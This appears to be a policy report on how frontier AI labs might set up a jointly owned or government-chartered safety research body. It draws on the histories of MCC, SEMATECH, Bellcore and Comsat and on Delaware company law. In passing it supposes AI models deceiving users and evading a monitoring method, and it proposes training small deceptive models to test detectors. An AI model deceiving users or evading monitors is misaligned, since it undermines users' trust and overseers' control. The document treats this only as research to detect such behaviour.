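Share ownership did little to hold the owners together, however, because each firm's shares were a small part of what it spent on MCC. Honeywell, for example, paid at most $500,000 for its shares as a founder, but one of its vice presidents said that it spent more than $16 million in the early years and got nothing for it. The shares were about 3% of that outlay. The rest of the money depended on programme agreements that each firm could decline to renew, so MCC's funding was almost as insecure as an association's dues. If AI labs want shares to secure their commitment,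 they will have to put much more of the money into shares.

The for-profit form made the spin-offs easier. A charity can also own shares in a company, but MCC had no public purpose to restrain it, and it gave its staff stock in the new companies. Critics of Fields thought this drew people away from the research the owners were paying for. An AI safety laboratory could face the same temptation if its scientists invented a test that a start-up could sell.

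Cassiman offers a more favourable view of joint ownership, arguing that it protects researchers from interference. Suppose that a company has *n* owners, and that each spends an amount *K* on finding out which research project would pay best. The more they spend between them, the higher the probability *P* that the board learns the answer and overrules the scientists. The best project is worth *G*, and there is a chance *α* that the scientists would have picked it anyway. If each unit of investigation costs *β*, an owner keeps investigating until

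P′(nK) × (1 − α) × G ÷ n = β

The left side is the owner's share of the gain from a little more investigation, and P′ is the resulting increase in the probability. With 20 owners, each one bears the full cost of its own scrutiny but receives only a twentieth of the benefit, so it leaves the work to others. In the model, even the owners' total spending on scrutiny falls as the number of owners rises. Good scientists care about choosing their own projects, so they are more willing to join when they expect less scrutiny.

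MCC's early years fit this account well. It had many owners, left its researchers alone and lost very few of them. Cassiman argues that turnover rose when the division heads took over, because they knew their own products and could judge projects more easily, which means a lower *β* and more interference. But budgets were also falling, which could also explain the departures. Cassiman attributes the second jump in turnover, in 1990, to a fall in *α* instead, so the model has some freedom to fit whatever happened. Turnover is also a poor measure of how useful the research was. Werner and several of the owners thought the early freedom was part of the problem, because it produced work nobody had asked for.

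The argument is still attractive for a safety laboratory, whose scientists ought to be free to follow awkward findings. However, the model assumes that the owners all want the same projects, and in safety research they often would not. If the laboratory planned to publish a serious flaw in one lab's AI model, that lab would gain a great deal from stopping publication and would keep the whole gain. Having 19 other owners would not weaken that incentive, though they could outvote the lab under majority rule.

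## How did SEMATECH work as a consortium with government money?

SEMATECH was a research consortium that American chipmakers founded in 1987 to improve how they made semiconductors. It had a laboratory in Austin, as MCC did, but it was a nonprofit with members rather than a company with shareholders. The Department of Defense paid about half of its costs for roughly eight years. SEMATECH spent about $200 million a year, so a membership body can evidently run a large laboratory, at least when a government shares the cost. Most of the evidence from SEMATECH concerns research, although it also wrote common methods for testing equipment, which is closer to what a standards body does.

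SEMATECH's founders were losing ground to Japan. Between 1981 and 1986, the world market share of American firms that made chips mainly for sale fell from 57% to 43%, according to *SEMATECH Progress and Prospects*, a report by a Commerce Department official (Mayer, 1989). A Defense Department task force warned in 1987 that the decline also threatened American weapons, which relied on advanced electronics. Thirteen firms joined SEMATECH that year and a fourteenth in 1988. They included Intel, Motorola and Texas Instruments, as well as IBM and AT&T, which had stayed out of MCC.

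### A nonprofit corporation with members

The founders incorporated SEMATECH in Delaware in August 1987 as a not-for-profit research corporation, according to *The SEMATECH Consortium's Start-up Activities* (1989), a report by Congress's audit agency, GAO (then called the General Accounting Office). SEMATECH's charter barred it from selling chips, and its bylaws barred it from considering how members developed, marketed or priced their own. The federal government owned no part of SEMATECH, but if the consortium closed, the charter let the board return a share of the remaining assets to the government.

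SEMATECH's not-for-profit status under Delaware law did not by itself exempt it from federal income tax. For about three years, SEMATECH had a policy that only members could buy equipment it helped develop during the first year it was available. Under the reasoning of the IRS's 1969 rulings on research associations, that privilege would have weakened a claim to 501(c)(6) status.

Each member signed a separate participation agreement that contained its heaviest duties. The firm had to pay in full for SEMATECH's first four years and give two years' notice before leaving. The agreement also set the rules for confidential information and intellectual property. Every member could use all of SEMATECH's technology, whereas an MCC shareholder saw only the results of programmes it had paid for.

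### Dues and the federal match

Members paid a levy. *SEMATECH Revisited* (Flamm and Wang, 2003) gives the original formula as 1% of a firm's semiconductor revenue, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of 15% of all members' combined payments. Members were to provide about $100 million a year, so the maximum was about $15 million. GAO's *SEMATECH's Technological Progress and Proposed R&D Program* (1992) gives the same range. Firms that used chips in their own equipment could be assessed on their chip purchases instead.

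The floor and the cap meant that small firms paid a larger share of their sales than large ones. A firm with $50 million in chip sales would pay $1 million, or 2% of its sales. At $500 million it would pay $5 million, or 1%, and at $3 billion it would pay the $15 million cap, or 0.5%. Each member had one vote whatever it paid. SEMATECH defended the cap as a way to stop the largest firms from dominating. A firm that joined late had to pay dues for every year since the start, which discouraged firms from waiting to see whether the consortium succeeded.

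Congress authorised the federal grants in December 1987, and the Defense Department provided about $100 million a year. Federal, state and local governments together could pay no more than half the cost of the research. Before releasing each payment, the department required SEMATECH's accountant to certify how much the members had contributed. A member that withheld its dues therefore also put federal money at risk, so the other members had a strong reason to object. By the end of 1991, the members had contributed $393 million and the Defense Department $370 million.

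The state of Texas, its university and the city of Austin also provided incentives, including a site and building work, which Mayer values at $68 million over the life of the programme.

The true public share of SEMATECH's funding was slightly higher than the accounts show, because some members passed part of their costs on to the government. GAO found that five of the 13 firms that replied had included their SEMATECH dues, or the cost of staff they lent to it, in the overheads they charged to federal contracts. One firm reported a total of $2.4 million over five years. A government that matches private contributions therefore has to check that it isn't also reimbursing them.

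The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which advises Congress on spending, had considered the case for a subsidy in 1987. According to GAO's summary of the CBO report, public money could be justified if it brought benefits beyond those to the firms themselves. CBO suggested that a subsidy could help national defence, spread knowledge to other chipmakers, and make computing cheaper for the rest of the economy.

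### Government influence without ownership

Each member firm had a seat on SEMATECH's board, and the equipment and materials suppliers shared a seat through their association, SEMI/SEMATECH. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which managed the federal grant, sent a programme manager who could speak but not vote. He also sat on a second board, made up of senior technical executives, which tracked projects. Fourteen technical committees, on subjects from lithography to safety, usually met four times a year. The members thus supplied far more technical supervision than the Frontier Model Forum's policy-focused board could.

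DARPA's influence came from its money. Before signing an agreement in May 1988, it got SEMATECH to promise more detailed plans and to commit at least 20% of the budget to work outside SEMATECH. The Defense Department also wanted more attention to flexible manufacturing, which makes small batches of specialised chips economical, and it withheld its share of the 1988 budget until SEMATECH satisfied it on this point. After that, DARPA approved the yearly plan but mostly left the management alone. CSIS's *Implementing the CHIPS Act*, a think-tank study of SEMATECH's lessons, points out that Congress had limited the department's power to change the research programme.

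Under the Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding SEMATECH*, the government could use SEMATECH's technology and trade secrets as a member could, and could pass them to defence contractors for military work but not for commercial use. Federal auditors could inspect the records. An AI safety laboratory should examine any such clause carefully, because some of the laboratory's findings could help an attacker.

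As part of SEMATECH's oversight, Congress had created an advisory council of five officials and seven outsiders, but almost two years later it had never met because the Defense Department hadn't sent the president the outsiders' names. The financial checks worked better. In the audit for 1991, which GAO reviewed, SEMATECH's outside accountants reported no material weaknesses in its controls. GAO was less satisfied with the 1990 accounts. Its *Assessment of the Financial Audit for SEMATECH's Activities in 1990* (1992) notes that they did not disclose payments to a chief operating officer after he had left.

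### Borrowing good people

SEMATECH was much better than MCC at borrowing staff. In 1991, 219 of its 716 workers were employees of member firms, typically on loan for two years. They made up nearly 60% of the technical staff.

SEMATECH sent its members descriptions of vacant posts, interviewed the people they proposed and decided where to place them. The home firm continued to pay each employee's salary, and SEMATECH reimbursed the firm. SEMATECH promised not to hire anyone permanently without the firm's consent. The number of people a firm could send to Austin depended largely on its dues. Engineers who returned to their firms could show colleagues how to use the new technology.

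The loaned staff seem to have been good. A senior employee on loan told GAO that his company screened seven applicants for every one it put forward. GAO drew 20 personnel files at random. Ten of the candidates had at least one "outstanding" rating from their interviews, six were rated only acceptable, and four had no rating on file. The interviewers were SEMATECH managers who needed to fill posts, so their ratings may have been generous. GAO later interviewed 19 people who had returned to their firms. Fourteen called the experience valuable or very valuable, and almost all would have gone again.

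Before setting these rules, SEMATECH had asked another semiconductor consortium what it had learned about borrowing staff. GAO doesn't name the consortium, but it may well have been MCC. AI labs could fairly easily copy the reimbursement and the promise not to poach. But the promise bound SEMATECH but not the other members, so a similar one would not stop a rival lab from hiring a researcher on loan.

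### From making chips to helping suppliers

SEMATECH first planned to spend more than 80% of its budget internally. Its staff would build a complete production line and use it to learn how to make advanced chips with fewer defects. AT&T and IBM each provided the technology for a memory chip to test the line. But AT&T considered its process proprietary, so SEMATECH could not share the detailed steps with the other members, who therefore had little to gain from further improvements to it.

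In early 1989 SEMATECH found that its members expected to buy less than 40% of the equipment for their advanced factories from American suppliers. At that rate many of those suppliers would not survive, leaving American chipmakers dependent on Japanese firms for their machines. SEMATECH cut back its own manufacturing work and began paying suppliers to improve existing equipment and develop the next generation. By 1991 it was spending about 48% of its budget on outside research, according to GAO's *Lessons Learned From SEMATECH* (1992). Most of this was with suppliers, but about $10 million a year went to research centres at universities and national laboratories.

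The new plan made cooperation easier, because the members competed to sell chips but bought similar machines. For example, several chipmakers had asked Silicon Valley Group for different modifications to a machine that processed the light-sensitive coating on silicon wafers, so the company was trying to develop 28 subsystems at once. A SEMATECH team ranked the requests and made the top ten the standard version, which saved nine months. SEMATECH also wrote a standard method for calculating what a machine would cost over its life, including the cost of defective wafers, and at least eight members adopted it. AI labs could similarly agree on how to judge the tests and monitoring tools they buy from outside firms, without showing one another how they train their models.

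The change of plan also left SEMATECH with expensive space and equipment it no longer needed. It had spent $177 million on its production facility and offices, but by 1992 it was using only about 60% of the facility's capacity. At the end of 1991 it held surplus equipment that had cost $55 million. Some of this had already served its purpose in tests, but SEMATECH had also ordered specialised machines for work it then dropped, and it could not cancel all the orders. It bought one memory tester for $500,000 in 1989 and sold it two years later for $105,000. A safety laboratory that is still unsure of its research plans would do better to rent computers at first.

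Members at first had a one-year exclusive right to buy new equipment from the suppliers SEMATECH helped. This gave members a lead, but it also kept the suppliers from making the sales to the rest of the world that they needed to survive. In 1991 SEMATECH replaced the exclusive right with a right to order and receive the equipment first. The president of VLSI Research, a market research firm, warned that non-members would become free riders if members got nothing special for their dues.

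### Departures and the end of federal money

Some members had joined for the original plan. LSI Logic and Harris told GAO that they had not received the returns they expected, and that they cared more about better manufacturing methods than about new equipment. An MCC shareholder could have declined to fund the new programme, but SEMATECH's members had to pay for the whole agenda or leave. LSI Logic and Micron withdrew in 1992, and Flamm and Wang count a third departure that year, which left 11 members.

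Six other members told GAO that they had at least broken even, and AT&T and Texas Instruments said that they had done so for the first time in 1991. NCR reported introducing new technology 9 to 12 months sooner because of SEMATECH. But GAO asked while Congress was deciding whether to renew the grant, so the firms had good reason to answer positively. Ten of the 12 remaining members indicated to GAO that they would not make up the difference if the government cut its share from $100 million to $80 million.

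GAO spoke to executives at ten chipmakers outside the consortium. Most said their companies were too small to afford the $1 million minimum, and the companies had generally gained little or nothing from SEMATECH. Half of the executives still thought it was improving the American industry's position at least moderately.

The government had planned to pay for five years, until the end of fiscal 1992, but had never decided what would justify stopping. SEMATECH officials suggested continuing the funding until one of the largest members withdrew for lack of benefits, which would have made the public subsidy depend on whether a few large firms were satisfied. The two sides agreed to end federal funding in fiscal 1996. DARPA's *SEMATECH* notes that by 1997 the consortium was operating without annual government money. A later amendment to the 1988 agreement kept DARPA's right to observe board meetings.

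After the federal subsidy ended, the members paid more than they had before. This is better evidence that they valued SEMATECH than anything they told GAO, because they were now spending only their own money. It doesn't show that they would have founded it without federal help. Robert Noyce, the Intel co-founder who was SEMATECH's first permanent chief executive, thought federal participation had been a major reason for the members' early commitment.

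Public money also came with an expectation that the benefits would go mainly to American-owned firms. SEMATECH turned away the Japanese chipmaker NEC in 1988, even though it had a factory in the United States. SEMATECH began working with foreign companies in 1995, and five of its 13 members were foreign by the time Flamm and Wang wrote. An AI safety laboratory with a national sponsor might face the same restriction, which would be a problem if the models that most needed study came from abroad.

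### Did members do less research of their own?

In 1996 the economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow estimated how membership affected firms' spending on research and development (R&D). As Flamm and Wang describe the study, it used data on 71 firms from 1971 to 1993 and an equation of roughly this form:

R(t) = firm effect + year effect + ρ × R(t−1) + σ × M(t)

R is a firm's R&D spending as a percentage of its sales, and M is 1 if the firm was a SEMATECH member that year and 0 otherwise. The firm effect accounts for lasting differences between firms, and the year effect accounts for changes that affected all of them. The lagged term is included because firms adjust their budgets gradually. The coefficient of interest is σ, the immediate change in R associated with membership.

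Irwin and Klenow reported that SEMATECH membership lowered firms' R&D spending by about 1.0 percentage point of sales, or 1.5 points when they gave more weight to firms with more assets. American firms that made chips for sale spent about 12% of sales on R&D in the mid-1980s, according to Mayer, so this would be a cut of roughly 9% to 13%. The R&D figures include members' SEMATECH dues, so spending on their own projects fell by more.

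Irwin and Klenow thought this result came from members no longer duplicating one another's work. If 14 firms would each have spent $1 million on the same test, and SEMATECH does it once for $1 million, total spending falls by $13 million without any firm learning less. They added that firms have good reason to save money this way without a subsidy. Another possibility is that members relied on SEMATECH to do the work and did less themselves, so the industry learned less than it otherwise would have.

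Flamm and Wang argue that the spending figures cannot settle this, because joint research can also lead firms to do more research of their own. Suppose two firms each need $30 million of preliminary research before they can start a $20 million project of their own that would earn $45 million. Neither will begin, because the total cost is $50 million. If they split the preliminary research, each pays $35 million in all, and both projects become worthwhile. Average spending could fall even if some firms responded this way.

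Flamm and Wang also found problems with the estimate. Only six of the 71 firms were SEMATECH members, and 12 were not directly involved in making semiconductors. When they reran the original data, they reproduced the weighted result, but the unweighted effect was almost zero. Among makers of integrated circuits alone, the weighted estimate was again a fall of about 1.5 points. Because budgets adjust gradually, the long-run effect is σ ÷ (1 − ρ) = 1.52 ÷ (1 − 0.34), or about 2.3 points. A version of the calculation using year-to-year changes showed no clear effect. Members may well have reduced their R&D, but how much is very uncertain.

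The difference between the two readings would matter a lot for AI labs. It would be fine if labs stopped duplicating each other's tests. But a lab that shrank its own safety team after joining a shared body would have fewer people able to apply what the body discovered. Before they start, the labs could at least record how much each of them spends on safety, and on what.

Two other studies that Flamm and Wang review looked at benefits instead of spending. Albert Link, David Teece and William Finan calculated the members' private rate of return on a sample of projects completed by April 1993. The members had never tracked these benefits consistently, so their figures were partly guesses, and the researchers counted a benefit as zero if a firm would not put a number on it. They thought their estimates were probably too low. They did not try to measure the return to society.

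John Horrigan studied how share prices moved after SEMATECH announced technical advances. Members that both made and used chips, such as IBM and Hewlett-Packard, clearly gained, while those that mainly sold chips, such as Intel, gained little. He also found some evidence that non-members gained, which fits CBO's argument that the knowledge would spread. However, investors' first reaction to an announcement is only a rough guide to the value of the advance.

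### Did SEMATECH rescue the American chip industry?

The American chip industry recovered. Its share of the world market rose from 34.9% in 1990 to 36.5% in 1991, according to the research firm Dataquest. American firms also increased the share of their chips that passed a final electrical test before leaving the wafer, from 60% in 1986 to 84% in 1991. Japanese firms improved from 75% to 93% over the same period, so the gap shrank from 15 points to nine. VLSI Research credited SEMATECH for this. SEMATECH also seems to have changed some purchases, as Intel planned to buy $150 million of equipment and materials from American suppliers instead of foreign ones.

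But much else was happening at the same time. The rising yen and higher labour, land and financing costs had made production in Japan more expensive. A 1986 trade agreement between the United States and Japan was meant to stop Japanese firms from selling chips below cost and to open their home market. *A Report to Congress*, by the Advisory Council on Federal Participation in SEMATECH, records that several members, including Intel and Texas Instruments, decided in 1989 to re-enter or expand in the memory chip market. AT&T warned GAO that American firms usually held their market share in recessions and lost it when demand returned.

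The timing also makes it hard to give SEMATECH most of the credit. Its largest effort, on machines that print circuit patterns onto wafers, was only beginning to yield products in 1992. GAO concluded that the decline had stopped but that SEMATECH's part in this was unclear. GAO expected American equipment only to match Japanese equipment by the end of that year, although SEMATECH had originally promised to restore American leadership in manufacturing. SEMATECH probably helped the suppliers and sped up some improvements, but we can't tell how much would have happened anyway, because there was no comparable American chip industry without a consortium.

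### MCC, SEMATECH and the Forum compared

The 2026 equivalents in this table are rough adjustments for American consumer prices.

| | MCC | SEMATECH | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Owners or members** | About 20 shareholders at its height | 14 members in 1988, 11 after the 1992 departures | 6 members |
| **Board** | One director per shareholder, with the chief executive as chair | One vote per member and one for the suppliers, plus a non-voting DARPA seat | One director appointed by each member |
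| **Yearly budget at the time** | About $70 million at its peak | About $200 million | About $3 million in the year to June 2025 |
| **Rough equivalent in 2026 dollars** | $200 million | $500 million | $3 million |
| **Staff** | Hundreds, including 188 researchers in early 1985 | 716 in 1991, of whom 219 were on loan from members | A small staff |
| **In-house research** | Most of its work | A production line for experiments, with about half the budget spent on outside research by 1991 | No laboratory; grants to outside scientists |
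| **Government role** | None in ownership; contracts supplied almost 40% of revenue by 1994 | About half the budget until 1996, approval of yearly plans, and rights to use the results | No ownership or board seat |

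## How would the labs set up a jointly owned subsidiary?

Frontier AI labs founding a company like MCC today would have more legal forms to choose from under American law than MCC's founders had in 1982. Delaware, the legal home of many large American companies, introduced the limited liability company in 1992 and the public benefit corporation in 2013. Under the Delaware Code's *Limited Liability Company Act*, registering a limited liability company costs $70, plus $400 a year after that. The labs would spend far more on lawyers, because they would have to agree on what each lab puts into the company and what it may take out.

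### Which kind of company?

The choice matters most when the labs' commercial interests conflict with the company's safety mission. Suppose three labs own the company, and its scientists discover that a popular monitoring method misses most attempts by AI models to deceive their users. All three sell products that rely on the method and want to delay publication.

An ordinary corporation doesn't need a specific mission. The Delaware Code allows its certificate of incorporation, the founding document, to state its purpose as any lawful activity. The directors owe their duties to the corporation and its stockholders, and no statute requires them to balance other people's interests against these, as the legal publisher Practical Law (2020) explains. Here the labs are the only stockholders, so if all three want to wait, the directors have little legal ground for refusing. The directors have a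 stronger position if only one lab objects, because they must serve the corporation as a whole and not just the lab that appointed them. The founders could write a narrow safety purpose into the certificate, but they could later vote to change it.

A public benefit corporation is also a for-profit company, but its certificate must name at least one specific benefit to people other than its stockholders. For a safety company, this might be reducing the dangers of advanced AI by researching them and publishing the results. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, the directors must balance that benefit against the stockholders' financial interests and the interests of others whom the company materially affects. They could therefore publish the finding even though it would reduce the labs' sales. They could probably also delay publication, because the law protects an informed and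 disinterested decision unless "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve" it. A director who works for one of the labs might not count as disinterested, which is a good reason to appoint some who don't.

However, only stockholders who together own at least 2% of the shares can sue an unlisted company's directors for failing to balance the interests properly. If three labs own all the shares, nobody else can take the board to court for neglecting safety. The founders could let a university or charity sue by giving it a 2% stake and preventing later share issues from diluting it. The company must report on its public benefit at least every two years, but only to its stockholders unless its certificate or bylaws require it to publish the report.

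Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so at least one likely founder knows the form well. The labs could not merge the Frontier Model Forum into such a company, because Delaware forbids a public benefit corporation from merging with a nonprofit corporation that has no stock.

A limited liability company (LLC) offers the most freedom because most of its rules come from a contract among its owners, called the LLC agreement. By default, its managers owe fiduciary duties, which require them to act loyally and carefully on someone else's behalf. The Delaware Code lets the agreement expand, restrict or eliminate those duties. The agreement can't remove the implied covenant of good faith and fair dealing, which roughly means that one party may not use the contract to cheat the others of what they bargained for.

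The three labs could agree that each manager may vote purely in the interest of the lab that appointed them. No manager would then have a duty to publish the finding, or even to do what was best for the company. The labs could instead require managers to put safety ahead of the owners' sales. Under the Delaware Code's *Limited Liability Company Act*, they could also require an outside organisation's consent to any change in the agreement. They would need to extend that requirement to mergers, which can otherwise amend an LLC agreement. With these terms, an LLC could protect the mission better than an ordinary public benefit corporation would, though a poorly drafted agreement could leave the mission unprotected.

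An LLC may also have a tax advantage, because a safety company would probably make losses every year. American tax law normally treats an LLC with several owners as a partnership, so its losses pass to the owners, who can generally set them against their own profits.

### Putting in money, computers and people

Under the Delaware Code, an LLC's owners may contribute cash, property or services, or a promise to provide them. One lab could therefore pay money while another supplied computers and a third provided staff. To divide the shares fairly, they would have to put a price on each contribution. Suppose one lab contributes $200 million in cash, and another contributes computing time that it normally sells for $200 million but that costs it $120 million to provide. If they value the computing time at its selling price, each lab owns half the company. If they value it at cost, the second lab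 owns $120 million ÷ $320 million, or 37.5%.

If a lab gives the company computers, the company owns them and can keep using them after a dispute. If the lab instead provides credit on its own cloud service, it might cut the company off, and the other labs would worry that it could observe experiments on their models. The company might do better to take cash and rent computers from a supplier that owns no part of it.

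The company would hire scientists under contracts that gave it the rights to their inventions. If the labs also lent it staff, as SEMATECH's members did, the labs would need a separate rule about who owned the inventions of those staff.

Only the labs can give the company access to their unreleased models, and they would need a detailed contract to do so. It would have to specify which models the company may study and how soon after training, whether its scientists may examine a model's internal workings or only send it prompts, and who keeps the model secure. The company could then sue a lab that withdrew a promised model after an embarrassing result. An LLC agreement can also set penalties for an owner that breaks its terms.

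Unlike the Forum, the company would have a laboratory, patents, enforceable rights to use models, and a large research staff. The owners could sell all of this together as a business and divide the proceeds.

### What the owners would agree among themselves

The owners of a corporation normally sign a shareholders' agreement in addition to its certificate and bylaws, while the owners of an LLC can put everything in the LLC agreement. The labs would have to agree on votes, funding, what the company may publish, who may buy shares, and how an owner can leave.

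The Delaware Code's default rules for LLCs, which apply unless the LLC agreement provides otherwise, would suit the labs badly. Owners manage the company in proportion to their shares of its profits, which makes little sense for a company that nobody expects to make a profit. Adding an owner requires the consent of every existing owner, so a single lab could keep out a new competitor whose models badly needed study.

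The labs would also want to keep their rivals from learning their secrets through the company. The Delaware Code lets an LLC's managers keep trade secrets from its owners for as long as the managers consider reasonable. The company could therefore study an unreleased Anthropic model without telling Google what the experiments revealed about how Anthropic had trained it. But each manager has a right to examine the company's information for purposes related to the job, so a manager who works for Google could learn the secret. The labs could restrict this right in the LLC agreement, or choose managers who work for none of them.

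### Licensing the results back

Lawyers distinguish between background intellectual property, which the partners bring to a venture, and foreground intellectual property, which the venture creates. A lab with software for examining the internal workings of models could keep ownership of it and license it to the company for research only. The company would own any new methods its staff developed and license them to the labs. These licences would probably be free and permanent, so that a lab could build the methods into its products and keep using them after selling its shares.

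Majewski (2004), in *How Do Consortia Organize Collaborative R&D?*, examined 142 contracts that research ventures had filed with the American antitrust authorities under a 1984 law that lowers the antitrust risk of joint research. In 36% of the contracts, the partners licensed their background intellectual property to one another. This may have helped them learn from each other, but Majewski suspects that many simply wanted protection from patent suits by their partners. In about a third of the contracts, each partner could veto the others' licensing of the venture's inventions to outsiders.

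Vetoes of this kind can help to stop knowledge from leaking, but they can also let one partner block another's later research or products. Majewski and Williamson (2004), in *Incomplete Contracting and the Structure of R&D Joint Venture Contracts*, studied 96 contracts and concluded that firms try to balance these two risks. In safety research, a veto could keep a working test for deception away from developers who needed it. The labs might limit the veto to findings that would help an attacker, and let someone who works for none of them decide which findings those are.

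### How far does limited liability go?

Under the Delaware Code, limited liability protects an LLC's owner only from debts that it would owe "solely by reason of being a member". If a lab built a faulty test from the company into its own product, injured customers could still sue the lab as the product's maker. A lab that knowingly used trade secrets that the company's staff had stolen could be liable for using them. Owning the company would also not protect the labs from antitrust claims over their agreements with one another.

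The labs might also have to guarantee the company's lease on computers, because a new research company has no sales. Limited liability would then not protect the labs from what might be the company's largest debt.

### Bellcore and the Munich centre

Bell Communications Research, known as Bellcore, was a much larger jointly owned company than MCC. Its founders were the seven regional companies that provided local telephone service after AT&T was broken up in 1984. According to the company history *Telcordia Technologies Inc*, the judge in the break-up case required them to create a common research and development operation for reasons of national security and emergency preparedness.

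The seven regional Bell companies owned Bellcore in equal parts and contributed equally to its budget, which RCR Wireless put at more than $1 billion in 1996. Applied research was a small part of its work, with a budget of about $72 million in 1984. Equal shares were simple to administer, and the owners had little to fear from one another while each served its own region. But by 1995 they had developed competitive strategies they no longer wanted to share, according to Lightwave's *Bellcore sell-off* (1995), and they put the company up for sale.

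The seven owners took about a year and a half to find a buyer for Bellcore. Tech Monitor suggested that the complex ownership had led to disagreements about how best to dispose of it. Science Applications International Corporation, a US government contractor, bought it for a reported $700 million (Kotelly, 1997, *New owner to unleash Bellcore expertise*). The owners planned to split the money equally, at about $100 million each. They kept the valuable "Bell" name, and Bellcore had to stop using it after a year.

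A similar sale of an AI safety company could be dangerous, because the company might hold unreleased models and know of unfixed weaknesses in them. The founders should agree at the start that each lab gets its models and confidential material back if the company changes hands.

The computer makers Bull, ICL and Siemens jointly owned the European Computer-Industry Research Centre in Munich and provided all its funding. According to Tech Monitor, an ICL executive said at the centre's tenth anniversary that ICL had sold a wide range of goods and services containing the centre's technology. ICL's Goldrush system, which divided work among many processors, came out of a research project in which the centre was a major partner. This is a better result than MCC had with its chip-design software. But the executive was speaking at a celebration, and the centre's owners can't take all the credit for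 Goldrush because the European Union had funded the project.

Both organisations did research mainly for their owners. This gave the researchers definite customers, which seems to have helped in Munich, but it also made Bellcore less useful to its owners once they no longer wanted to share their plans. The owners had partly separate home markets, the computer makers in France, Britain and Germany and the telephone companies in different parts of the United States. Frontier labs sell to the same customers worldwide, so they would begin in roughly the position that led Bellcore's owners to sell the company.

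### What do rival firms usually do?

Rivals that want to do research together seldom set up a company. Only three of the 142 ventures in Majewski's sample were equity joint ventures. In almost half of the 142, the partners outsourced the research to a third party, usually splitting the cost equally. Others divided the work so that each firm did its own part and kept the rights to what it invented. Scientists or engineers moved between the partners' sites in only 14% of the ventures, and rivals were particularly unlikely to allow this.

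Majewski measured rivalry by squaring each industry's share of a venture's members and adding up the squares. The index is 1 if all the members are in the same industry and 0.25 if four members come from four different industries. Majewski reports that for an average venture, an increase of 0.24 in the index (one standard deviation) raises the probability of outsourcing from 47% to nearly 72%.

This probably overstates the effect for most groups, because in the same regressions rivalry mattered less as the number of members grew. If a venture has *n* member firms, the simplest of the regressions implies that the probability rises by roughly

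(1.039 − 0.140 × n) × 0.24

This comes to about 15 percentage points with three firms and close to zero with seven. These figures are rough because such interactions are hard to interpret exactly in this kind of model. Larger groups were more likely to outsource in any case.

Outsourcing lets rivals share costs without showing each other their methods, and no partner can quietly do less than its share of the work. But it gives them little chance to combine what they know. Outsourcing was more common in research on reducing pollution, which resembles AI safety research in that firms share a problem and may have nothing to sell at the end. It was less common in software, which is closer to what AI labs make.

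These results are less discouraging for a joint company that hires its own scientists, because it would protect the labs' methods in much the same way as an outside contractor. Majewski's examples of organisations that can take on outsourced research include Bellcore and SEMATECH, which firms owned or belonged to jointly. A joint company that relied on researchers borrowed from rival labs would not offer the same protection.

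Oxley and Sampson drew their sample of 208 alliances, all begun in 1996, from public announcements instead of the antitrust register. About a fifth were joint ventures. Firms in the same industry were more likely than others to use a contract, although Oxley and Sampson had expected direct competitors to want the extra protection of a joint venture. Competitors tended to limit their joint work to research, but this tendency was statistically weak for firms in the same industry and stronger for firms based in the same country, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are. Alliances of more than two firms were more likely to be joint ventures, which is mildly encouraging for a company owned by several labs.

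Both studies looked at which arrangements firms chose, not how well those arrangements worked. Majewski's sample includes only the 15% of registered ventures that submitted their contracts, and those ventures may not be typical. Frankort (2013) cites evidence that partners pass more knowledge to each other in joint ventures than under contracts. AI labs would welcome this when they wanted to combine their expertise but worry about it when they had secrets to protect.

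The subsidiary would eventually need access to the labs' unreleased models, but it could start with research that doesn't require them. For example, it could train small models of its own to behave deceptively and check which tests detected the deception. The labs could give it access to their models once it had shown that it could keep them secure.

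## Could a government charter the research body itself?

A jointly owned subsidiary needs its owners' consent for its funding, its access to models, and usually its mission. A government could instead charter the research body. In the United States, Congress can do this by statute, but an agency that does it without a specific law takes a large legal risk. In 2025 the Commerce Department cut off funding to Natcast, a semiconductor research nonprofit, saying the previous administration had created it illegally.

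### What would a charter add?

If a statutory charter sets the body's mission, only the legislature can change it, whereas the owners of a private company can usually vote to change its purpose. The charter could therefore require the body to publish its findings about dangerous models even if every lab that paid for it objected.

A statute can also authorise public money, but doesn't guarantee that it will continue. In July 2025 Congress cancelled about $1.1 billion that it had already approved for the Corporation for Public Broadcasting, a nonprofit it had authorised in 1967. The corporation announced within weeks that it would close.

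Government-appointed directors could outvote labs that wanted to suppress a result, but the government has its own interests in AI, as a buyer of military systems and a possible regulator of the labs. The government could also give the body classified intelligence, for example about foreign attempts to steal models. It could do this without a charter, since private contractors can hold security clearances, but a statute could require the government to share.

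Congress can exempt a chartered body from antitrust law, but it has to do so explicitly. When it authorised the satellite company Comsat in 1962, it instead required the company and its owners to act consistently with the antitrust laws.

In return, a chartered body can expect government audits, questions from legislators, and a founding law that is slow to change.

### Comsat: a private company with public directors

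The Communications Satellite Act of 1962 authorized Comsat, a for-profit company that would help build an international satellite system. Communications companies could own up to half the shares, and other investors bought the rest. The communications companies elected six of the original 15 directors, the other shareholders elected six, and the U.S. president appointed three with the Senate's consent. If the two groups of shareholders disagreed, the president's three directors could decide the vote.

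No communications company could vote for more than three directors. AT&T bought about 29% of the shares in 1964, far more than any other company, so without this rule it might have chosen all six of the industry's directors. A charter for a safety body could use a similar limit to stop Google from dominating smaller labs.

Comsat is better evidence about governance than about research. It had a substantial laboratory, but it made its money by selling satellite services, and a safety body would have little to sell. Comsat's charter was also slow to change. Lockheed Martin agreed to buy the company in 1998 but could not complete the purchase until 2000, after Congress lifted the statutory limits on its ownership.

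### When is a corporation part of the government?

A chartered body that counts as part of the government must respect constitutional rights. In the leading case, *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995), the artist Michael Lebron sued the passenger railway Amtrak for refusing to display his political advertisement on a billboard in New York's Penn Station. Congress had declared in the law that set up Amtrak that it was not a government agency. The Supreme Court held that this declaration settled whether statutes on matters such as procurement applied to Amtrak, but could not free it from the First Amendment, which protects speech from government restriction.

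Under *Lebron*, a corporation is part of the government for this purpose if the government created it by special law to further governmental objectives and keeps permanent authority to appoint a majority of its directors. Amtrak met this test, but Comsat would have failed it because the president appointed only a fifth of its board.

The constitutional limits would be manageable for a safety body. If the body demanded a lab's unreleased model, the lab could invoke the Fourth Amendment's protection against unreasonable searches, but a body that studied models by agreement would rarely need to demand one. Its scientists would gain some protection when they spoke publicly as private citizens. Making binding rules would raise harder questions about giving public power to a private body, as it has for FINRA, the private regulator of American stockbrokers. Founders who want to keep the body outside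 *Lebron* can give the government a minority of the board seats.

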